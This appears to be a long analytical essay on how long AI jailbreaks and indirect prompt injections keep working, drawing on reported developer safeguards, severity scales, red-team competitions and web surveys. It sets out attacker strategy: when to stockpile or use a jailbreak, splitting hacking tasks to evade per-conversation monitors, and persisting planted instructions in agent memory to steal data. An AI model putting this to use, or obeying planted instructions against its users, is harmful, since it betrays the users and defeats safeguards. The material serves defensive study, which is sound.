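Anthropic doesn't expect to stop every jailbreak. Before the launch, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports, more than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, but the company still said that people would probably find one eventually. Anthropic adds in a footnote that jailbreaks are generally harder to find and patch than ordinary software flaws. Its plan is to limit what each jailbreak is worth and how long it lasts:

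1. Train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and put classifiers around it, so that most jailbreaks either fail or unlock only one narrow behaviour.
2. Make a universal jailbreak very expensive to find.
3. Keep records of all traffic for 30 days and look through them for misuse.
4. When a jailbreak turns up, shut it down and update the classifiers.

Narrowness matters because a serious cyberattack usually takes several steps. If each step needs its own narrow jailbreak, they must all work at the time of the attack, whereas an attacker with a universal jailbreak depends on only one. But an attacker who has only narrow jailbreaks can improve his odds by using other tools for the easy steps and saving the jailbreaks for the steps only Fable 5 can do.

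The records help detect attacks that no single request would reveal. CMOtech UK reports that Anthropic wants to use them to detect new jailbreaks and behaviour spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms. This kind of monitoring is especially likely to catch a jailbreak that takes a long search to build. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have found universal jailbreaks by automated search, but the search set off many flags.

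Thirty days is much longer than the day or two of memory that Blacklight's developers suggested for their detector of similar queries. It also lets Anthropic search past traffic for other users of a jailbreak once it learns of one. If it learns of a jailbreak on 1 August, it can search the traffic of July but not of May, so it might never find an attacker who used the jailbreak a few times in May and then stopped.

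Businesses that send confidential material to the model don't want anyone to store it, and Anthropic acknowledged that its retention policy had a real drawback. Axios reports that the company introduced an alternative for business customers along with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the alternative can protect their data as well as storing nothing would, while still letting the company police misuse. If many customers switch, Anthropic's ability to trace an old jailbreak will depend on what the alternative lets it see.

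The last step depends on someone finding the jailbreak and reporting it. Anthropic has opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons, which Anthropic handles through a more secretive programme. For the most severe cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying a preliminary fix as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it sets no deadline for finishing.

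### Rating jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. It has since published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). The rating combines scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
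- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

None of the four shows how many models or products a jailbreak works on. The second comes closest, but it counts tasks and targets, so a jailbreak that unlocks ten kinds of attack on Fable 5 alone would score higher than one that unlocks a single kind on every model on the market.

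The scale has no score for durability either. The nearest equivalent is that, after adding up the scores, the assessor may raise the rating for several reasons, including that the weakness will take a long time to patch. The assessor forecasts the patch time when the report comes in. The adjustment doesn't record how long the jailbreak had already worked or whether it came back after a fix.

Ratings can still change over time, because the first score depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak gets a zero, even though it works as well as before. The Amazon technique would probably get a zero too,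 since by Anthropic's account many other models could do the same thing.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has also published an industry-wide version, the Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that it scores roughly the same four things from zero to three, and that the gain in capability limits how high or low the final rating can be. As Tom's Hardware describes it, the framework doesn't score how long a jailbreak lasts or how many models it works on. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

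Counting models isn't difficult. 0DIN, the company with the catalogue of old jailbreaks, does so in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of the tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of the tested models it affects. The other two terms cover how well the jailbreak adapts to different subjects and how dangerous the answers are. A jailbreak that works on every model tested gets 4 points for that alone, while one that works on only one of ten models from five vendors gets 0.65. These points are a rough measure of coverage, but they weight all vendors equally and don't account for the instructions and filters in each customer's product. The score also has no term for time.

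Durability is harder to score because nobody knows it when the report arrives. Someone has to keep testing the jailbreak and record when it stops working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would collect reports, pass them to every affected company and publish how long each company took to fix its models. Companies now set their own timetables, and outsiders usually can't find out how long a repair took. The 18 days for Fable 5 are an exception, mainly because the government had taken the model offline and people were waiting for it to come back.

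## When an attacker keeps a working attack in reserve

Records of how long jailbreaks last can cover only those that somebody reports or notices. An attacker who finds a good jailbreak has a reason to hold it back, because each use gives the developer a chance to spot it and fix the weakness. He may also save it because he expects next year's models to be far more useful to him than today's. The 2026 Substack essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* concludes that defenders may be overestimating their safeguards, since they see only the attacks that people are willing to reveal now.

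The author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are already stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no direct evidence. The essay also describes skilled people who don't yet bother with jailbreaks because current models are too weak for their purposes. If they start when models improve, attacks will get stronger even if nobody has stockpiled any.

### The best time to use a jailbreak

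The author uses a small mathematical model to work out when saving a jailbreak would pay. Suppose the attacker waits d months. The jailbreak has a half-life of h months, and the capability of AI models doubles every t months. A working jailbreak is worth 1 today and gains another 1 with each doubling, so one that would earn $100 now would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Then:

chance that it still works = 2^(−d/h)

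value if it works = 1 + d/t

expected value U(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

To find the best wait, take the derivative:

U′(d) = 2^(−d/h) × [1/t − (ln 2/h) × (1 + d/t)]

The part in square brackets is zero when d = h/ln 2 − t. In this model a jailbreak lasts h/ln 2 on average, or about 1.44h, so the best wait is that average minus one doubling time. If the result is negative, the attacker does best to use the jailbreak at once.

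For t, the essay takes 4.3 months from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Waiting then pays only if the half-life is longer than about three months:

| Half-life | Best wait | Chance it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 2.0 | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 4.0 | 1.90 |
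| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 8.1 | 3.35 |

With a half-life of six months, the attacker who waits gives up a guaranteed payoff of 1 for a roughly 60% chance of 2. The average gain is 22%, but many people would turn down that gamble. If he waits about 11 months, he does no better on average than by using the jailbreak immediately.

### Using it now and again later

The model allows only one use. Axelrod and Iliev's model of cyber conflict, by contrast, allows an attack to survive being used.

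Using the jailbreak today may not lead to a fix, and allowing for this makes a big difference. Let s be the chance that it doesn't, and count the value of using the jailbreak today as 1. With a half-life of six months, an attacker who uses it now and plans to use it again in 4.4 months can expect a total value of 1 + 1.22s. If he saves it until then, he can expect 1.22, so using it now is better whenever s is above about 18%. With a half-life of twelve months, s has to be above about 47%.

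A spy who sends a few careful requests from a fresh account might well do better than those odds, although he may get less out of the model than someone who uses the jailbreak freely. The essay mentions that groups might limit their use of a jailbreak instead of holding it back completely. Defenders would still see too little of it, but the jailbreak would already be doing harm.

### Checking that it still works

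An attacker who stores a jailbreak for a year needs to know whether it still works. Testing it means using it, which may reveal it to the defender.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of attack that seems well suited to being kept in reserve. A supervising model receives a hacking task, splits it into what look like ordinary engineering jobs, and gives each one to a stronger model in a fresh conversation. On a set of difficult hacking exercises, the supervising model solved none by itself but 36.7% to 40.0% with this method. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor that reads one conversation at a time caught about a fifth of these attacks. The attacker could presumably swap in better models as they came out, which supports the idea that an attack can gain value while it is held in reserve.

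One defence groups similar requests from different accounts and asks another model to review a group once enough suspicion has built up around it. In simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it stopped at least one request in 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for the standard monitor at the same false-alarm rate.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of this defence. The defence also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers kept reusing variants of the same attack, even after switching accounts. An attacker who retests his jailbreak every month could leave a similar pattern of repeated attempts. If he never tests it, he may not learn that it has stopped working until he needs it.

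### Models that change in steps

The smooth curve in the essay's model depends on the risk of failure being the same every month. But a jailbreak may work for months and then fail on the day a new model comes out, as most of the public prompts for GPT-3.5 did in November 2023. Models also become more capable in steps.

Suppose a new model comes out every six months, and each release has a 50% chance of ending the jailbreak. The half-life is still six months. Just after the next release, a working jailbreak would be worth 1 + 6/4.3, or about 2.4, so its expected value would be 1.20. After two releases, the expected value would be 0.95. The attacker therefore does best to use it just after the next release, for nearly the same gain as in the smooth model.

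Waiting becomes much more attractive if the developer keeps the old model available with its old filters. An attacker whose jailbreak fails on the new model can then use it on the old one, which raises his expected value to about 1.70. But developers can update filters between releases, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, and a new filter may cover the old models too.

If attackers save jailbreaks, strong new ones should appear soon after major releases. But that timing would be hard to interpret as evidence of saving, because honest researchers also test new models most eagerly when they come out.

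### What a better model is worth to the attacker

The author acknowledges that value might grow faster or slower than the straight line in the model. If value doubled whenever capability doubled, the expected value would be 2^(d/t − d/h), and there would be no best date to wait for. An attacker would always gain by waiting longer if the jailbreak's half-life were more than 4.3 months, and would do best to use it today if the half-life were shorter. So the model can't give a trustworthy date unless we know how value grows.

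For many criminals, a jailbreak may gain little value as models improve. In *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks*, Saxe argues that attackers look for the easiest way to get what they want, and that new technical abilities don't automatically lead to more attacks. He notes that criminals have adopted AI only gradually, even where it is cheap and needs no special skill. Someone who uses a chatbot to write scam emails gains little from a model that can also break into a bank, and has no reason to wait for it. An attacker has the most reason to wait when he can't yet achieve his goal. If the jailbreak is worth nothing to him now, the best wait is h/ln 2, where h is the half-life, or 8.7 months for a half-life of six months.

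The model also treats the half-life and the growth in capability as unrelated. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another, and found that success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A stored jailbreak that needs adjusting for each new model could therefore become harder to use as targets improve, unless the attacker can adjust it with a newer model. But Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a model's capability accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in how well it resists jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), and attributes the improvement in safety to the developers' engineering work.

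### Rivals and testers

Someone else may find the same jailbreak and use it first. The essay includes this among the things that shorten the half-life, but it has no rival who also chooses when to act. If rivals get the jailbreak fixed at a rate r per month, in addition to the other risks, the best wait becomes:

d = 1/(ln 2/h + r) − t

With a half-life of six months and a 10% monthly chance that a rival ruins the jailbreak, the best wait falls from 4.4 months to about a week. If two attackers each suspect that the other has the jailbreak, both have a reason to attack even sooner. The same formula applies to an attacker who wants money sooner rather than later, with r as the rate at which he discounts later income.

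Testers can have the same effect as rivals. The UK AI Security Institute, where Davies works, looks for jailbreaks and reports them so that developers can fix them. Developers also train filters on invented examples of misuse, which may stop an attack that nobody has used. Davies says the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. An expert who can replace a jailbreak in seven hours still has little reason to save it. He has more reason if he expects new ones to become very hard to find while his own keeps working.

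The argument also holds only if the defender responds to the attacks he sees. The author admits that some developers may not, since new models are sometimes vulnerable to very common jailbreaks. An attacker facing such a developer can use his jailbreak today and again next year.

### How long software exploits last

People who break into computers have faced this choice for much longer. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Governments keep some of these flaws secret for later use.

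In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study for the research organization RAND, Ablon and Bogart measured how long such secrets last. They had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities and their exploits, almost 40% of which were still publicly unknown, according to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*. They estimated that an average of 6.9 years passed between private discovery and public disclosure. A quarter of the vulnerabilities stayed secret for less than a year and a half, and a quarter for more than nine and a half years.

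These figures fit the curve in the essay's model fairly well. If the risk of a flaw becoming public were the same every year and the average life were 6.9 years, a quarter of the flaws would become public within 2.0 years, half within 4.8 and three quarters within 9.6. The Intercept (2017) reports that the researchers found no trait that predicted how long a flaw would last, and that makers didn't fix severe flaws any sooner than minor ones.

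Ablon and Bogart also estimated that other people independently find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a given year. This rate matters to a government deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, which discusses the US process for making these decisions, argues that if flaws last long enough and rediscovery is rare enough, even officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose one.

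The true overlap between secret collections could be higher. When presenting the study, Ablon cautioned that the results apply only to similar collections, and that she and Bogart had compared private data with public data. The comparison would have missed any flaw that two governments had both found and kept secret.

### Why jailbreaks may not last as long

The essay cites the RAND study's median life of about five years. In the model, an attacker would hold a jailbreak with a five-year half-life for almost seven years. No current language model is likely to be in service by then, and nobody knows whether capability will still be doubling every 4.3 months.

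A flaw in software can survive for years because nobody has a reason to rewrite that part of the program. A language model has no separate part that contains the jailbreak, and training a replacement model can change the responses to all prompts at once. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, even retraining from scratch on the same data made many reliable jailbreaks less reliable.

A software exploit also keeps some of its value after the maker learns of the weakness, because fixes take time to reach users. Anthropic examined a set of fixes for the Firefox browser and found a median gap of 19 days between a fix and the release that delivered it. Businesses often take weeks or months to install fixes. A fix for a hosted model like Fable 5, by contrast, reaches all its users almost at once.

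Jailbreaks have some advantages over software exploits as attacks to keep in reserve. A fix for a software flaw usually closes it completely, but changing a few words can make a blocked prompt work again. An attacker who stores the technique and writes a new prompt when needed may therefore be able to use it for much longer than any single prompt would work.

The software figures may be out of date too. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) describes a "deluge" of vulnerabilities that AI models are now finding and exploiting. Simon Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used curl project, as saying that he spends hours a day on security reports and that many are really good. If AI tools lead many people to the same flaws, secret flaws will probably become public sooner than they did in 2017. Secret jailbreaks could also become public sooner, since Panfilov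 and colleagues found that more capable models are better at jailbreaking other models.

### Measuring the half-life

The half-life in the essay's model is that of a jailbreak its owner hasn't used. Counts of public jailbreaks don't measure this, because developers can train against public prompts, and a secret jailbreak may last much longer.

To estimate the half-life, testers would need a collection of jailbreaks that they had kept secret from the people who build the defences. They would have to try each one every month on the current models and filters, with the same requests, number of tries and way of judging answers, and record when it stopped working. They would also have to count the time contributed by jailbreaks that still worked when the study ended. If the risk is constant, the estimate is:

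h = ln 2 × (total months under observation) / (number that failed)

Suppose testers track a collection of jailbreaks for a combined 240 months, and 20 of them fail in that time. The estimated half-life is 8.3 months, but with so few failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.4 to 13.6 months. The best wait could be anywhere from 3.5 to 15 months.

A developer could run this study on its own systems, where the tests wouldn't reveal the prompts to outsiders. But it would have to leave known weaknesses unfixed during the study, which is hard to justify for dangerous ones. It could instead use jailbreaks that unlock only minor misbehaviour, though these may not last as long as the ones a well-funded group would save. If it also gave a random half of them to the team that builds the filters, it could measure how much sooner a jailbreak fails once defenders have seen it.

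## Instructions planted for AI agents to read

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks with tools, for example by reading email, browsing the web or running code. An attacker who hides an instruction in a web page must wait for somebody's agent to read it and can't reword it on the day that happens, whereas he could still reword a jailbreak kept in reserve.

Indirect prompt injection means planting text in a web page, email or document so that an agent will read and obey it. In a typical case, a user asks an assistant to summarize their unread emails, and one email from an attacker contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages to him. This can work because the model receives the user's request and the emails together, and it can't reliably tell instructions from material it is only supposed to read.

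The user is the victim of a planted instruction, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. The planted instruction also needn't ask for anything forbidden. Forwarding an email is a normal task for an assistant, so a model that refuses every harmful request might still forward one when a planted instruction tells it to.

### Writing for an unknown agent

The attacker has to fix the text in advance, like someone who alters a photo before posting it, and he usually doesn't know which agents will read it. They may run different models, with different tools, permissions and filters. The share of readings on which the text works is:

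S = Σ wᵢ × cᵢ × pᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of readings by agents with configuration i. The term cᵢ is 1 if such an agent has the tools and permissions that the instruction requires, and 0 if not. For example, an instruction to send an email has no effect on an agent that can't send email, even if the model would follow it. The term pᵢ is the chance that the agent follows the instruction and no filter stops it.

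The attacker gets little feedback. He may learn that an attack worked when stolen data arrives, but he usually can't tell a failed attack from a page that no agent read.

### Getting in and staying in

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that these attacks have come to resemble malware. They divide them into seven stages, though an attacker can skip some:

1. Initial access: the planted text reaches the model.
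2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do something it would normally refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the model looks up which tools and data the agent has, and the attack uses the answer.
4. Persistence: the instruction survives beyond a single use of the model.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
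7. Actions on objective: the agent does what the attacker wanted, such as stealing data.

Planted instructions can persist in two main ways. In the weaker form, the text stays in an email or shared document and takes effect again whenever the agent retrieves it. In the stronger form, the agent saves the instruction in its long-term memory, such as the "memories" feature in ChatGPT, and reads it in every later conversation. One visit to a malicious web page could compromise a user's assistant for months.

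Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Their table shows persistence in 17 of them: none of the three from 2023, five of the 12 from 2024 and 12 of the 21 since. Their text also gives six for 2024, which would make the total 18. Of the 17, nine relied on retrieval, six on memory or similar stored settings, one on a code repository and one on a single continuing session.

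Many of the 36 were demonstrations by researchers, who tend to publish new and elaborate attacks. The increase therefore shows that persistence has become possible in more products, but it is weak evidence of how common persistence is in real attacks.

Persistence is also different from attack durability. An instruction can persist in the memory an agent keeps for one user after the developer has stopped the same text from getting into anybody else's. Brodt and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it outlasts a single use of the model, but they don't measure how long it lasts.

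Two of the other stages would help an attacker who doesn't know his target. Reconnaissance lets one fixed text adapt to whatever agent reads it, and command and control lets the attacker change his instructions later. Only one of the 36 cases included reconnaissance, and only two included command and control through the model itself. In one of those two, ChatGPT's memory held an instruction to keep checking a public website for new ones.

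### Developers' tests of their own models

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind runs automated attacks against past, current and future versions of its Gemini models. The researchers created 2,000 conversations, each containing a different secret, such as a passport number. The attacking software tuned a planted text on some of the conversations, and the researchers tested that text on 500 others. The text succeeded only if it made Gemini send a secret that the attacker had never seen.

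In every setting, at least one of three attack methods produced a text that worked against Gemini 2.0 without defences in over 70% of the test conversations. So one fixed text can work in many conversations. But the researchers tuned each text to one model, one set of tools and one user request, and assumed the agent always retrieved it. They also left out the filters Google puts around the public version.

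Shi and colleagues found that many defences did well against a fixed set of attacks but failed after small changes to those attacks. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks from this programme, but Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem one solves and moves on from. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

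Anthropic reports how often prompt injections succeed against Claude Opus 4.5 when attackers try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results, which come from a test by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% within ten and over 99% within 100, so attacks that worked on some targets evidently kept failing on others.

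The kind of agent mattered even more. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that all 200 attempts to attack the next model, Opus 4.6, failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

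Models from the same company also differ greatly. In the system card for Opus 5, a document about the model's safety tests, Anthropic gives success rates with the safeguards off. "Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | not given |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

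The Opus 4.8 result comes from a browser test. VentureBeat reports that professional testers attacked the model in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. That rate must be for the model with safeguards on, since some attacks succeeded without them. The result is excellent, but finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't rule out a success rate of 1% or 2% in others.

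A developer can also weaken these attacks without changing the model. Anthropic tested its browser agent against software that adapts its attacks and gets 100 attempts per environment. With Opus 4.5, new safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 7.6% to 1.4%. A planted text that got past the old safeguards could stop working as soon as new ones are deployed, and whoever planted it would have no way to find out why.

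### The same text on fifteen models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by Gray Swan. In the main rounds, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. A successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep the agent's final answer from revealing this to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

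The attackers could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause, and the organizers had asked developers to turn off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as upper limits for attacks of this kind.

They then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, unchanged, on the 13 models and two others. Four models that can't process images got a slightly smaller set. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, a model anyone can download. These rates are higher than those in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked at least once.

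How well an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model they will face would therefore do better to develop their text against the strongest model they can get, though finding an attack that works may take many attempts.

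The rerun also offers a rare comparison between a model and its successor, with the attacks working 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favors the newer model because the set includes attacks chosen for having worked on the older one. But there were at most 369 of those, and even if all of them had worked again, the remaining attacks would have succeeded at least 36% of the time. So most of the improvement seems real, and text planted to attack the older model would have become much less effective after the upgrade.

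This experiment changed only the model and kept the conversation and tools the same for each attack, so the results probably overstate how well a planted text would work against an unknown agent.

*CounterSteer* (2026), which proposes a defence that adjusts a model's internal activity, also tested how much warnings in an agent's instructions reduce the success of attacks that people had written against other models. When these attacks were replayed, 7.0% worked while the agent had two short warnings against following planted instructions, and 25.4% worked with both warnings removed. Either warning alone gave nearly as much protection as both.

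At least 90% of the successful attacks on each of the two models tested imitated the format of a real conversation or tool request. Most attacks in the collection were disguised to evade a detector, and these worked only about 0.4% of the time. Disguising an attack to get past one defender's filter seems to have done little to help it against other defenders.

### Injections found on the web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches, partly by hand. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The method misses injections that are disguised, in other languages or worded in new ways, so the true number is higher.

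Most of the injections were meant to disrupt AI systems that read the page, protect its content from reuse or reveal automated visitors. About 1,500 promoted a product, website or person, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, so a developer could block most of the current ones fairly easily.

These texts can stay online for a long time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. That isn't the share of injections that last a year, because the sample leaves out any that appeared and were removed before October 2025. A better indication is that about 34% of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone when Khodayari and colleagues rechecked them in January 2026. At that rate, half would disappear in about five months. Some of these may only have been hidden from automated browsers.

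Like old jailbreak prompts, an injection can stay online without working. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarize the page containing the injection. Nobody had tuned the injections to these models. Each model received every page in four formats, and the injections succeeded in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%).

Injections worked 3.9% of the time when the software reduced the page to plain text, and 0.2% when it passed on the raw response from the website. Plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers. Part of the difference is because some models couldn't handle the much longer raw version. Small models given plain text obeyed most often, at 8.0%. The tests only had a model summarize pages, without a complete agent, so they don't show how often an agent would have caused harm.

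Google has run a similar search, which drew on 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, excluding social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that Google looked for known patterns and used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. Most of the injections it found seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website authors, according to Google's post, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some tried to make an agent delete all the files on its user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to succeed.

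Khodayari and colleagues note that Google also found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. That growth is fast, but it seems to have started from a low base, and the figure covers attempts rather than victims.

### Low odds and many readers

The variety among agents gives them some protection. A different model, a warning in the instructions or another way of reading the page can each make a planted text several times less likely to work. But Dziemian and colleagues argue that even low success rates matter when agents may process thousands of outside inputs a day. An attacker who reaches enough agents can also succeed with a text that fails on most of them.

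Most of those thousands of inputs are harmless, though, and the risk depends on how many malicious texts an agent reads. About once every four months, an agent that read 1,000 random web pages a day would come across one of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found in their web search, and it would very rarely be an attempt at theft. An attacker can raise these odds by emailing his text directly to many people.

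Suppose he gets a million agents to read the same text once each. The numbers here are invented, except that 4% is close to the average for plain text in the web study:

| Agents | Number | Chance that the text works | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack the necessary tool or permission | 900,000 | 0% | 0 |
| Have it, and are well defended | 90,000 | 0.02% | 18 |
| Have it, and are poorly defended | 10,000 | 4% | 400 |

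The text works on only 0.04% of the agents, but the attacker still gets 418 victims. If each is worth $10 to him, he earns about $4,000 from one text. An attacker trying to get into one particular agent he knew nothing about would have a 0.04% chance. So variety among agents is a good defence against an attacker with a specific target, as long as he can't find out which product the target uses, but a much weaker one against an attacker who will take any victim.

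But a text that a million agents read is also more likely to reach someone who reports it. If one reading in 10,000 leads to a report, the attacker can expect about four victims before the first one. If only one in a million does, he can expect about 418. In general, the expected number of victims before the first report is:

chance of success per reading / chance of a report per reading

Planting a text more widely produces more successes but also more reports, so a low success rate is enough for the attacker only if reports are even rarer than successes. In the web study, commercial models such as GPT pointed out the injection in 25.1% of trials. Most users would probably ignore such a warning, but a developer that collected warnings from all its users could find a widely planted text very quickly.

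A report doesn't end the attack everywhere, though. The developers of the well-defended agents may block the text within days, but those agents account for only 18 of the 418 victims. The other 400 victims have agents whose owners are probably the slowest to update them. Any of those agents that have stored the instruction in memory may keep obeying it even after someone takes the page down.

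## What published attack studies measure

Finding out how long a planted instruction keeps working on neglected agents requires retesting it, which researchers seldom do for any kind of attack. Several groups have audited research in this field, and their counts help explain why.

### The audit of 88 papers

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviews the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that the four leading computer security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. It answers the same twelve questions about each paper.

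Of the papers, 27% didn't mention cost, while 57% tried to measure it in some way. Nearly 80% tested only a model, without the other components that surround a model in a product. Only about 20% experimented on a system in real use, and that figure is generous because it includes tests on popular downloadable models such as YOLO. None of the real systems was what Apruzzese and colleagues call invisible, meaning that the attacker, like the man in the patterned shirt, can't directly observe how the system responded.

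None of the audit's twelve questions covered whether anyone had repeated an attack later, so its results don't show how rare retests were. Retests may be rare because most of the papers attacked a model that the researchers had built themselves and that nobody was going to update.

These figures describe the field just before chatbots became popular, and some were already changing. The share of papers that measured cost rose from under 30% in 2019 to over 60% in 2020 and 2021.

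### Facebook, a phishing detector and a contest

Apruzzese and colleagues, several of whom worked in industry, also described three real cases. The first is Facebook's spam defence, which has four layers. They check for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's, and finally check the content of the post. The last layer contains the sort of model that most papers attack. When Facebook blocks a post, the spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may get a different response next time. A success rate measured on the last layer alone could therefore be very different from the share of spam that gets through.

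The second case is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector checks features such as the logo and passes pages with uncertain scores to human analysts. In July 2022, it gave uncertain scores to 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages, until they found 100 that seemed designed to evade the detector.

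The phishers used simple tricks, such as restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). The researchers saw no sign of gradient methods, which are common in academic attacks and use a model's internals to calculate the most misleading small change, but they say they can't rule them out. Their sample also excludes any page that fooled the detector completely, because the detector would have confidently scored it as harmless and it would never have reached the analysts.

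Phishers have distorted text for decades to defeat text-recognition software, and the technique still works, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. Nobody recorded how long any single phishing page evaded detection.

The third case is a 2021 contest in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page on every detector. The organizers ranked these teams by how few queries they sent, and a team of two won with 320. But the winners finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the third-place team, a single person, took 12 days and 608 queries. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see how the others did. Even so, the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. The fourth team sent 9,982, but had automated them and probably spent little time on them.

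### What outsiders can reach

Researchers also tend to assume more access than a real attacker would have. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could see or change in their systems, and compared the answers with the assumptions behind six much-studied kinds of attack.

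All six attacks were possible against some of the systems, but studies of poisoning often assumed that the attacker could alter an unrealistic share of the training data, and studies of black-box evasion assumed that the attacker could make too many queries. Outsiders could usually either both query a model and see its answers, or do neither. Grosse and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn, online communities and personal contacts, so the sample wasn't random. They note that they asked mainly about public access, so attackers may have more opportunities than they found.

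A query limit affects how long an attack keeps working, as well as whether it works at first. If an attack takes thousands of queries to build and the product allows only a few hundred, the attacker may have built it on a surrogate model and will have trouble repairing it when an update breaks it.

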